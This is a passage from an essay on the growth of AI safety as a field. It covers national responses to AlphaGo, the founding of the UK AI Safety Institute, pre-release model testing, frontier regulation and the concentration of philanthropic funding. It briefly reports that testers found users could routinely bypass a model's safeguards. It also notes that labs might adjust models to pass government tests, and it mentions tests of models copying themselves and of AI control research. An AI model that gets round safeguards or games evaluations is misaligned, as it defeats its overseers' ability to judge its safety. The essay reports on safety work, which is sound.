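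The policy outlasted Park, whom the Constitutional Court removed from office in March 2017. Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* reported that her successor, Moon Jae-in, continued it. It also reported that nearly nine in ten South Koreans expected the Fourth Industrial Revolution to shrink the job market, so the investment evidently hadn't calmed people down. By June 2025 the government was planning to invest more than 16 trillion won in AI over five years, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*, though by then ChatGPT was a far more obvious reason to spend than AlphaGo.

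### China's plans

China also chose to compete, apparently with less fear. Its newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening. In May 2016, two months after the match in Seoul, the government issued a three-year AI plan, according to SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute. The plan was part of "Internet Plus", a program from 2015, so AlphaGo probably wasn't its main cause. According to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, the government was aiming for an AI market worth about $15 billion by 2018.

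In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. In July the State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which is better known than the 2016 plan and aimed to make China the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. The 2016 plan shows that China was already moving in this direction, so the common description of AlphaGo as China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a space race, somewhat overstates its role. The 2017 plan called for laws, ethical rules and safety supervision, but mainly to support the growth of the industry.

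The strongest institutional response to AlphaGo was to compete in AI, and in South Korea this was also the best-documented response. But the Chinese case suggests that a government could respond this way without much public alarm. At least one government plan also addressed safety. According to SPRi, an American research plan of October 2016 made the safety and security of AI systems one of its seven strategies, though nothing indicates that AlphaGo was the reason.

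### Trigger or confirmation?

The case for AlphaGo as a trigger rests mostly on timing. Within a year of the match, a major funder had adopted AI risk as a priority, Russell had founded a center, and several thousand researchers had signed the Asilomar principles. Some students probably also chose AI safety because of AlphaGo, but nobody has counted them, and their decisions wouldn't appear in grant records.

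However, nearly all the people behind these events had been at work before 2016, and the reasons they gave were mostly older than the match. In South Korea, by comparison, the effect of the match is easy to find. The president named AlphaGo as a reason, the announcement came within two days, and newspapers connected the two immediately. If the match had done as much for AI safety, the field's founders and funders would probably have said so, since a famous victory would have made a persuasive opening for a grant announcement. Krakovna and Russell did discuss the match, as evidence that their concern was justified.

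As confirmation of existing concerns, AlphaGo may have made recruits easier to find and skeptical colleagues more polite, and it gave people in existing organizations a reason to hurry. Nobody was in a position to use Deep Blue this way in 1997.

Publicity may still have helped the field, even though the field started before the match. Hawking, Musk and Bostrom had created a smaller wave of alarm in 2014, and Musk gave money within months. Advances in machine learning had made their warnings more believable and also made AlphaGo possible, so the field and the match partly share a cause. If Lee had won, the Puerto Rico agenda, the grants and OpenAI would all still have existed, and Russell's center would probably have opened anyway, but the South Korean government would probably not have promised a trillion won that week.

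## What did ChatGPT add to a field that already existed?

Britain first responded to ChatGPT much as South Korea had responded to AlphaGo, by trying to catch up. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. The government wanted "sovereign capabilities" and wide adoption of the technology, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British policy by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025). A month earlier, ministers had written that regulating these models would be premature, but by November the taskforce had become the world's first government institute for AI safety.

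Two open letters helped change the government's direction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had organized the Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, called for a six-month pause in training any system larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model. Almost anyone could support the institute's 2015 letter, which had asked for safe and beneficial AI, but the new letter asked companies to interrupt their work, and they didn't. Russell and Musk signed it, as did Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor. In Parliament, the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the letter and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe.

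On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The worry was already at least nine years old. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who had just left Google to speak freely. Hinton is close to the high-status dissenter in Frickel and Gross's theory, the kind of person nobody could find in 1997.

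The three company heads also met Sunak in Downing Street that month. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak surprised them by asking why they had signed such a worrying statement. But the meeting took place about three weeks before a speech Sunak gave on June 12, and so about a week before the statement came out. Either Sunak knew about the signatures in advance or TIME's two anonymous sources merged two conversations. TIME also says Sunak invited the visitors to a summit he was already planning, while Ritchie and colleagues write that the visitors argued for Britain to lead one. Sunak left the meeting with a promise that the government could examine the companies' new models before release.

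### From taskforce to institute

Several people helped create the British institute. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to TIME. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, who paused his PhD to join her department in April. UKTN (2024) reported that when Rajkumar left in 2024, Hogarth said he had done "an extraordinary amount to make the AI Safety Institute happen".

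In June 2023, three months after Hogarth signed the pause letter, Sunak put him in charge of the taskforce and turned it toward safety. Rajkumar was the only researcher in the department of roughly 1,500 civil servants with experience of frontier AI, the most capable models of the time. Within 11 weeks the taskforce had hired people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's center at Berkeley, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The taskforce's second report (2023) and Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024) describe the more senior recruits who followed.

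| Person | Announced | Came from | Work in government |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ian Hogarth | June 2023 | Technology investing | Chair |
| Yarin Gal | September 2023 | Machine learning group at Oxford | Research director |
| David Krueger | September 2023 | Deep learning and alignment group at Cambridge | Helped plan the research, left by February 2024 |
| Jade Leung | October 2023 | OpenAI, where she led work on governing advanced AI | Later chief technology officer |
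| Rumman Chowdhury | October 2023 | Humane Intelligence, and earlier Twitter's AI ethics team | Social harms, left by February 2024 |
| Geoffrey Irving | February 2024 | Google DeepMind, and earlier OpenAI | Research director |
| Chris Summerfield | February 2024 | Cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | Research director for societal impacts |

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. That is an unusual way to judge a government body, but it gives a rough idea of how much the institute inherited. By January 2024 it had 23 technical researchers with 168 years of experience, or about seven years each. ChatGPT was then 14 months old, so they could have gained at most this many of those years since its release:

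23 × 14/12 ≈ 27 years

At least 141 of the 168 years, or 84 percent, therefore predated ChatGPT. The estimate assumes that both figures cover the same people, and experience with frontier AI isn't necessarily experience with safety. Still, the government was clearly hiring people whom universities, companies and nonprofits had already trained.

At first, the institute therefore moved existing researchers between organizations more than it added new ones. Each hire from Redwood or DeepMind left a vacancy there, and the field grew only if someone filled it. But the institute's posts were new, and they count toward ChatGPT's contribution under the five-year test.

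The institute's founders also named ChatGPT as a reason for creating it, which AI safety's founders and funders had not done with AlphaGo. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a minister called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The foreword is partly advertising, and the letters and GPT-4, which came after ChatGPT, may also have influenced the decision. But the government had one relevant researcher in June, and is unlikely to have founded the institute in November without some such shock.

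### Bletchley and the institutes that followed

Sunak announced the institute in late October 2023 and launched it on November 2, the second day of a summit at Bletchley Park. The idea of a summit was older than ChatGPT. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed one on the ethical use of AI, to be held in London by the end of 2019.

Some Conservatives objected to inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement would mean much less without it. China, the United States, the European Union and 26 other signatories endorsed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The summit also led to an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and nine companies agreed to let governments test their models before and after release. Six months later, in Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese startup Zhipu promised to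 write safety frameworks, although China itself didn't sign that summit's declaration.

The United States announced its own institute at the same time as Britain, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes all three as technical government bodies focused on safety testing, with no power to regulate. The American institute had a tenth of the British budget and around a dozen staff. It recruited Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, founded a research nonprofit, and sat on the British taskforce's advisory board. The two governments were evidently recruiting from the same small community. According to the British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, ten such bodies belonged to an international network by November 2024.

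### Testing models before release

Some people already had jobs testing unreleased models for dangerous abilities before any government offered such work. ARC Evals, part of Christiano's nonprofit, had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to see whether they could copy themselves and adapt without human help. The British taskforce took on ARC Evals as a partner. State employees, who owed nothing to the developer, could now do the testing too.

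Sunak's agreement gave Britain "early or priority access", but nobody had settled what that meant. TIME reports that officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The companies refused, partly because other governments would then ask for the same thing. Officials dropped the request when they realized they could run their planned tests by chatting with the models.

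The models ran on the companies' computers, so a company could watch the tests and might adjust its model to pass them. The companies therefore agreed not to keep logs or make individual testers identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it about a harmless virus. Irving reasons that a model that can give detailed experimental advice on a harmless virus can do so for a dangerous one.

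By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In joint tests on a version of Claude, the British and American institutes found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. Tests can reveal dangers, but Irving told TIME that the science isn't strong enough to rule them out, so the institute can't certify a model as safe.

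The AI Security Institute also can't make a company fix anything. Irving said that in a voluntary system it's hard to avoid having to stay on good terms with the companies. When TIME wrote about the institute, the institute often kept secret both its results and whether the companies had acted on them. It has since published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a general account of two years of testing. The report found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, but it doesn't show whether testing made any particular model safer.

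### Laws about models instead of uses

Lawyers and policy researchers were writing about AI well before ChatGPT, and the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021. Most rules that governments considered covered uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a loan or a job. British ministers said for years that they would regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself".

ChatGPT made that approach harder to defend, because one model could write essays, computer code and medical advice. In 2023 researchers began publishing on "frontier AI regulation", the idea of placing duties on developers of the most powerful models. Because these models take enormous amounts of computation to train, governments could in principle regulate only a handful of models and leave most companies alone. EU legislators adopted a version of this idea, with a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training.

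Much of the later writing was about where to set such a limit and how to keep it meaningful. Ritchie and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used for the most capable models grows fourfold each year. A developer at a tenth of the limit whose computation grows at that rate will reach it in log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, so the limit will soon cover more than a handful of developers. Better algorithms also let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so some of those models can fall below the limit. Other writers objected that regulating the frontier would concentrate power in a few companies, or that it relied on speculative threats to national security.

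Britain contributed a good deal to this literature but did little to regulate AI by law. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but a year after winning the 2024 election it had not introduced them.

### Did the 2023 response neglect present harms?

Critics of the Bletchley summit said its organizers had defined safety too narrowly. Ministers talked about extinction when AI errors had already caused people to lose state benefits and mistranslations had led to refused asylum claims. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts similarly accused the institutes of neglecting fairness and bias, and of being too close to industry. AlgorithmWatch (2025), a nonprofit that studies the social effects of automated decisions, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making human-level AI the sole focus. It argues that effective altruism, a movement that tries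 to use evidence to do the most good, gets outsized resources because its ideas suit Silicon Valley.

Byline Times (2023) directed this criticism at Christiano. It reported that he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time, and that the British government wouldn't say whether he still had a financial interest in the company. Similar complaints later came from the political right. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed Open Philanthropy's money for public hostility to AI. Open Philanthropy replied in Fortune (2025) that AI had enormous potential but also posed unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view.

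The critics were largely right about the emphasis, although social harm was one of the four subjects the taskforce demonstrated at Bletchley, and the institute made societal impacts one of its four areas of testing. Chowdhury, the recruit best known for work on social harms, left about three months after her appointment was announced. Summerfield's arrival to lead the work on societal impacts only partly addresses the complaint.

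Whether the emphasis on extreme risks was a mistake is less clear. The account by Ritchie and colleagues suggests a good defense: British policy had spent the previous six years almost entirely on present harms, so extreme risks were the neglected subject in 2022. Parliamentary committees examined bias in 2016 and 2018, and the 2018 committee called the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligence. The government also set up a center for data ethics in 2018. Admittedly, attention to present harms doesn't guarantee protection from them, and one peer called the government's 2023 plan for existing regulators "toothless exhortation". But that criticism is an argument for strengthening regulators, which abandoning the tests of frontier models wouldn't have done.

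There is also little sign that work on extreme risks crowded out the rest. *Whose Safety?* found that ethics kept its share of conference papers while safety grew, and participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study didn't forget present harms. But neither study measured how ministers spend their time, and the critics might reasonably say that this was their complaint.

### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

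On February 14, 2025, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In doing so, the government conceded much of what critics had said about the institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its future had already been in doubt after Trump's election because many Republicans were hostile to regulation.

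The new names changed the research less than one might expect. The British institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, and it kept its staff and main subjects under its new name. Its research in 2026 includes a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, a traditional safety question. The American center stayed within the national standards agency and continued to test models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

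The British institute now has the stronger position of the two. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, report that it was the only organization outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. They also credit it with an industry of more than 12,500 people who check AI systems for customers. That seems generous, because the government had already published a plan for such an industry in 2021. The institute has survived two changes of prime minister since Sunak. In September 2026, Leung gave up her full-time posts there and in Downing Street for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

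*The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation get louder. The institute depends on the goodwill of companies that a stricter government might want to restrain.

### Alarm in late 2026

Four years after ChatGPT's release, the alarm had reached courts and parliaments. OpenAI was facing lawsuits over alleged harm to users, including minors. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reports that British MPs were worried about losing control of AI and that a parliamentary committee published a report on AI safety in mid-November 2026.

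On November 30 Byrne, an MP, asked about companies that were starting to use AI to improve AI. Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, replied by reading from a letter by the AI Security Institute. Its researchers believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Burnham called the speed at which AI had risen as an issue "unbelievable" and wanted the G20 to reach an agreement in 2027. He had asked the United Nations for global standards in September, a few hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety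 should be an issue for governments*.

So far this later alarm has led mainly to political action, including lawsuits, speeches and a proposed agreement. These may eventually lead to research, but none of them provides research posts or recurring funding. It is early to judge, since Sunak's government took five months after ChatGPT's release to announce even a taskforce, and initially gave it a different job.

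Research helped cause the alarm this time. In May 2023 Sunak had to ask three company heads how dangerous their products were, whereas the government's own researchers warned Burnham. Most of their jobs would not have existed without the alarm of 2023.

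## How much did funders decide?

In 2014 two organizations did almost all AI safety research: the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. Together they spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). By 2016 more than 50 organizations had AI safety programs, and total spending was about $6.6 million. Donors' plans for 2026 total well over $1 billion.

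The two most important early donors arrived after the field had begun. Musk donated in January 2015, and Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant that August. Neither was needed to start the field, but they could still have decided how big it became and what its researchers worked on.

### Elon Musk's $10 million

Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants shortly after the Puerto Rico conference. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2015) reported that he was already one of its advisers and that most of the money would go to technical research.

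The institute set aside about $6 million for a first competition, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy followed the judging, concluded that $6 million wouldn't cover all the strongest proposals, and added $1,186,000. The competition funded 37 projects. About £1 million went to Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge center, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

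These grants probably explain most of the field's growth in 2016. AI Impacts tried to count money when researchers spent it, so grants from 2015 show up mainly in 2016. In the budgets behind its estimate, the institute's grants account for about $2.1 million of the $3.3 million increase between 2015 and 2016, and DeepMind and OpenAI account for most of the rest. The split is rough because it depends on a guess about how quickly universities spend grants. The AlphaGo match was also in 2016, but the winners of the grant competition had their awards about eight months before it.

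### The $30 million grant to OpenAI

Open Philanthropy's grants for technical AI safety came to $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. In October 2016, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put the organization's AI giving to date at about $7.5 million. Subtracting the 2015 grants leaves about $6.3 million for 2016, which supports the figure for that year.

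By coincidence, AI Impacts' estimate of the whole field's spending in 2016 is also $6.56 million. Both figures can be right because grant money is spent after it is awarded. Open Philanthropy gave Russell's new center $5.5 million that year, and the center had barely begun to spend it.

The jump in 2017 came mostly from one grant. In March, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years. Without it, the 2017 total is $13.2 million, about twice the 2016 total. That remainder includes $3.75 million for MIRI (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*, 2017) and almost $2 million for Bostrom's institute (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support*, 2017).

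The OpenAI grant paid for little safety research directly, because it was general support for an organization that mostly worked on making AI more capable. AI Impacts estimated that OpenAI had at most about 1.5 full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, and that each cost roughly $300,000 a year. That comes to at most about $450,000 a year, while the grant provided $10 million a year.

Open Philanthropy mainly wanted influence over OpenAI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with another member, oversaw its safety and governance work. He and his colleagues reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than organizations that only tried to reduce risks. They were right about OpenAI's importance, but it is hard to tell whether the board seat made its work any safer.

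The grant can't have created OpenAI, which was already more than a year old when it was made. In a forum discussion, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter who had talked to Karnofsky thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have needed to raise money sooner. The discussion also includes a question about whether OpenAI might have run out of money before it could persuade Microsoft to invest.

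### Money and press attention

Funding and press attention often moved in opposite directions. Coverage of AI in American and British quality newspapers declined after 2018, while Open Philanthropy's technical-safety grants rose to $81.7 million in 2021. More surprisingly, its giving fell short of projections based on an earlier trend for two years after ChatGPT's release.

Four months before ChatGPT's release, Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the organization's yearly AI giving and projected $105 million for 2025. The line explains only 40 percent of the variation. Grilo reports growth of $9 million a year, but the projections for 2025 and 2030 imply $13 million. Working back from $105 million at these two rates gives $79–87 million for 2023 and $92–96 million for 2024. Actual AI safety grants were lower, at about $46 million in 2023 and $63.6 million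 in 2024, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*.

Giving then rose sharply. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave about $409 million in 2025, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). That is almost four times the projection.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | $1.19 million | Technical safety |
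| 2016 | $6.56 million | Technical safety |
| 2017 | $43.2 million ($13.2 million without OpenAI) | Technical safety |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Technical safety |
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | AI safety |
| 2025 | $409 million | Its AI fund, plus a fund for global catastrophic risks |
| 2026 | About $1 billion expected | All catastrophic risks |

These figures exaggerate the jump somewhat, partly because their coverage changes. Of the $409 million, $85 million came from the broader fund, and some of that may have had little to do with AI. Coefficient also records the full amount of a multi-year grant in the year it is awarded. Its 2025 total therefore includes $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. But the AI fund alone awarded $324 million, about three times Grilo's projection.

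The $1 billion for 2026 is a planned amount. By the fall, Coefficient's public lists for the two funds showed $287 million for the year. Manifund notes that the lists omitted three known grants worth at least $240 million. Including those grants brings the total to at least $527 million, roughly half the planned amount.

ChatGPT could plausibly have increased donations after a delay of two or three years, since Peters and Hogwood found delays in several policy areas. But AI models also became much more capable during that time, which would have given donors reason to give more in 2025 even if they had ignored the news coverage.

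Grants for AI governance, meaning work on laws, institutions and international agreements, look at first like a better case for the influence of alarm. They rose 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. But they had already reached $10.3 million in 2022, and ChatGPT came out with only a month of that year left. The rise therefore splits into two steps:

18.4 / 0.4 = (10.3 / 0.4) × (18.4 / 10.3) ≈ 25.8 × 1.8 ≈ 46

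Governance grants grew almost 26-fold, to $10.3 million, before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and 1.8-fold in the following year. In dollars the two increases were closer, with the first accounting for $9.9 million of the $18 million total, or 55 percent. ChatGPT may well have contributed to the second increase, but grants had nearly tripled the year before, from $3.6 million to $10.3 million.

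The series also seems to leave out the largest governance grant of the period. In 2019 Open Philanthropy promised $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, the grant adds $11 million to each year from 2019 to 2023. With the grant included, 72 percent of the dollar increase came by 2022. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI governance work when ChatGPT appeared. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* refers to Joe Biden as president-elect, which dates it to about the end of 2020.

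### Did governments overtake the donors?

Some people think government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The main evidence is a count of 79 grants with a published recipient and amount, worth $764 million in all. Governments gave $339 million of this, most of it since 2023.

| Government program | Amount | In dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK taskforce and Alignment Project | £100 million and £27 million | $159 million |
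| Safeguarded AI, from the UK research agency ARIA | £59 million | $74 million |
| Canada's safety institute | C$50 million over five years | $36.5 million |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million over two years | $20 million |
| Australia's safety institute | A$29.9 million over four years | $19.7 million |
| US safety institute | $10 million | $10 million |
| A program of the US defense research agency DARPA | $10 million | $10 million |
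| EU AI Office | €9.1 million | $9.8 million |

Philanthropists are ahead even in this count if we include every year, with $415 million. The count also omits much of their money. It includes only $177 million from Open Philanthropy and Coefficient for the whole period, less than half of what Coefficient's two funds gave in 2025 alone. Coefficient also said it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. Either 2025 figure exceeds all the government money in the table.

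Some of the money counted as government funding comes from private sources. The British government's Alignment Project pools contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million. Many of the amounts are multi-year budgets, which agencies may not spend in full.

The count also leaves out most of the government funding for Britain's institute, which has a regular budget of about £50 million (roughly $62 million) a year.

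Governments may have outspent philanthropic funders on AI safety in 2023. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* attributes about $80 million that year to the three largest philanthropic funders: Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The British government announced £100 million ($125 million) that April. Governments were ahead if the whole sum is counted in 2023, but probably behind if it is spread over three years. Governments and donors may have been about level in 2024, and donors were clearly ahead by 2025.

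Other figures from the same count need correcting. It shows the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving falling from $42 million in 2023 to $24 million in 2024, but the fund's own chart shows a rise from $33 million to $41 million. The count also records no grants for testing dangerous AI capabilities before 2024, although the fund supported ARC Evals in 2023.

The count is especially misleading on interpretability, because many of the field's funders were companies and the count leaves out salaries at AI companies. Grants assigned to the subject total about $1 million, while papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller company, Conjecture, together spent about $32 million a year on safety teams. The National Science Foundation's program also invited research on the internal logic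 of models.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In November 2022 AI safety lost a large donor for reasons unconnected to research. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had opened that February and given AI safety projects an estimated $32 million by August. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts the loss at several hundred million dollars a year in expected funding across all the causes that effective altruists support.

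This resembles a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one possible cause and leaves the others alone. By one count, the number of AI safety preprints rose from 427 in 2022 to 890 in 2023. If donors decided how much research took place, the field should have slowed down in 2023 instead.

Unfortunately for the experiment, OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after the bankruptcy. The change after November 2022 combines two effects:

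observed change = effect of the lost money + effect of ChatGPT

Losing the money could have reduced research a great deal while ChatGPT increased it by even more, or the loss could have made hardly any difference. Many papers from 2023 must have relied on salaries and grants from before the collapse, so any damage might not have appeared until later.

A better test would compare organizations that relied on FTX with similar ones that didn't. If ChatGPT helped both groups equally, any difference in how they changed would show the effect of the lost money. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

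One case suggests that funders would find it difficult to stop research by cutting grants. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy, received $6.6 million from FTX in July 2022. Its grants from Open Philanthropy then fell from $10.7 million in 2022 to $5.3 million in 2023. Redwood still set out a new research program, AI control, in 2023, though it may have had enough money in the bank to do so.

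The field survived without FTX's future support, so that support wasn't essential. But losing Open Philanthropy would have been a much harder test, because FTX had been a donor for less than a year and had given AI safety at most about 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's total for 2021.

### The large funders of 2026

Most of the biggest funders in 2026 were already active before ChatGPT.

| Funder | Active before ChatGPT? | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
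| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Yes, first AI grant in 2015 | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | No | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | Yes, founded in 2018 | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | Yes, founded in 2019 | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | Probably not | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Yes, founded in 2019 | $35 million | $64 million |

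Manifund lists 13 funders, whose expected giving for 2026 adds up to about $1.85 billion. The four older funders in the table account for 74 percent of that. (Some money appears twice, because funders give to one another.)

The alarm over ChatGPT therefore can't explain why most of these funders exist, but it may help explain why they now give so much more. A funder's founding date also may not show when its donors became worried. Longview was founded in 2018, but it mostly advises rich donors on where to give, so it may be directing money from people who became worried in 2024.

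The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, owes much of its wealth to ChatGPT's commercial success rather than to the alarm. In June 2026 it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people's use of AI. It hadn't published a list of recipients by November 1.

New funds from the 2023 wave have been small by comparison. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set up the AI Safety Fund that October with just over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, and narrowed the scope for its remaining money. The fund announced no grants in the first ten months of 2026 and appears to be winding down. If it closes after spending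 its initial money, it would fail the five-year test.

In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years, and in October the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years. It is too early to know whether either will lead to lasting work.

### Did the funders follow the researchers?

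One objection to giving donors the credit is that researchers persuaded them. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk's reason for his gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Karnofsky relied heavily on conversations with three junior researchers. OpenAI's staff first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the much larger grant in response.

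The 2015 competition also suggests that more researchers were willing to do the work than funders could pay for. Researchers submitted nearly 300 proposals within months, and the funders had to turn down most of them. That fits McCarthy and Zald's emphasis on resources. However, some applicants may have become interested because money was available. According to Open Philanthropy, these were the first grants that explicitly sought mainstream academic work on AI safety.

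Open Philanthropy thought some of the winning projects would probably have found money elsewhere, but it was far from clear that most would have. If most would not have, the donors made a real difference to how much research took place in 2016 and 2017, even though researchers had given them the idea.

Donors also affected what people studied, sometimes by accident. The competition's organizers told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win. Some applicants from leading institutions dropped out despite having strong proposals, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason. It thought the small budgets might also explain why deep learning, the technique behind AlphaGo, was somewhat underrepresented among the winners.

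Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about the institute's research agenda, and gave it a larger grant a year later. MIRI's researchers evidently could disagree with their funder and still receive money.

It is also hard to tell who followed whom when the same people were on both sides. According to Open Philanthropy, Daniel Dewey helped run the 2015 competition and later became its program officer for AI risk. Dario Amodei reviewed applications for the competition as an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and was working at OpenAI by the time of the $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, another of its advisers who worked at OpenAI, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties make it easier to fund a good idea quickly, but harder for outsiders to trust the decision.

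### Dependence on a few donors

Coefficient gave about 72 percent of the 2025 total from the funders on Manifund's list. Counting by organization understates the concentration, because the same donors fund several of them. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, finances most of Coefficient's work with his wife, Cari Tuna. He also supplied $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Tallinn supplied the other $34 million. Moskovitz and Tallinn were among the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expected to give about $45 million in its first round.

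Funding from several sponsors can still depend on one of them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to a safety research nonprofit and names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists a single $28.7 million grant from Coefficient. If that grant is part of the announced total, as the dates suggest, Coefficient supplied up to 96 percent of the money.

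Concentrated funding has some advantages, since a donor who knows the field can move faster than a government and pay for unpopular research. But a researcher may hesitate to criticize someone who pays most of the salaries in the field, and one funder's mistake can affect dozens of organizations. Private donors can also stop paying whenever they like. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements.

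Some funders have tried to limit conflicts of interest. The Astralis Foundation refuses money from the major AI companies and their employees. When Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI company, it normally donates its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees propose.

The next large sums may come from AI companies. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much money could reach AI safety from the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders. In the main scenario, available funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field could use only $0.92 billion of it well that year.

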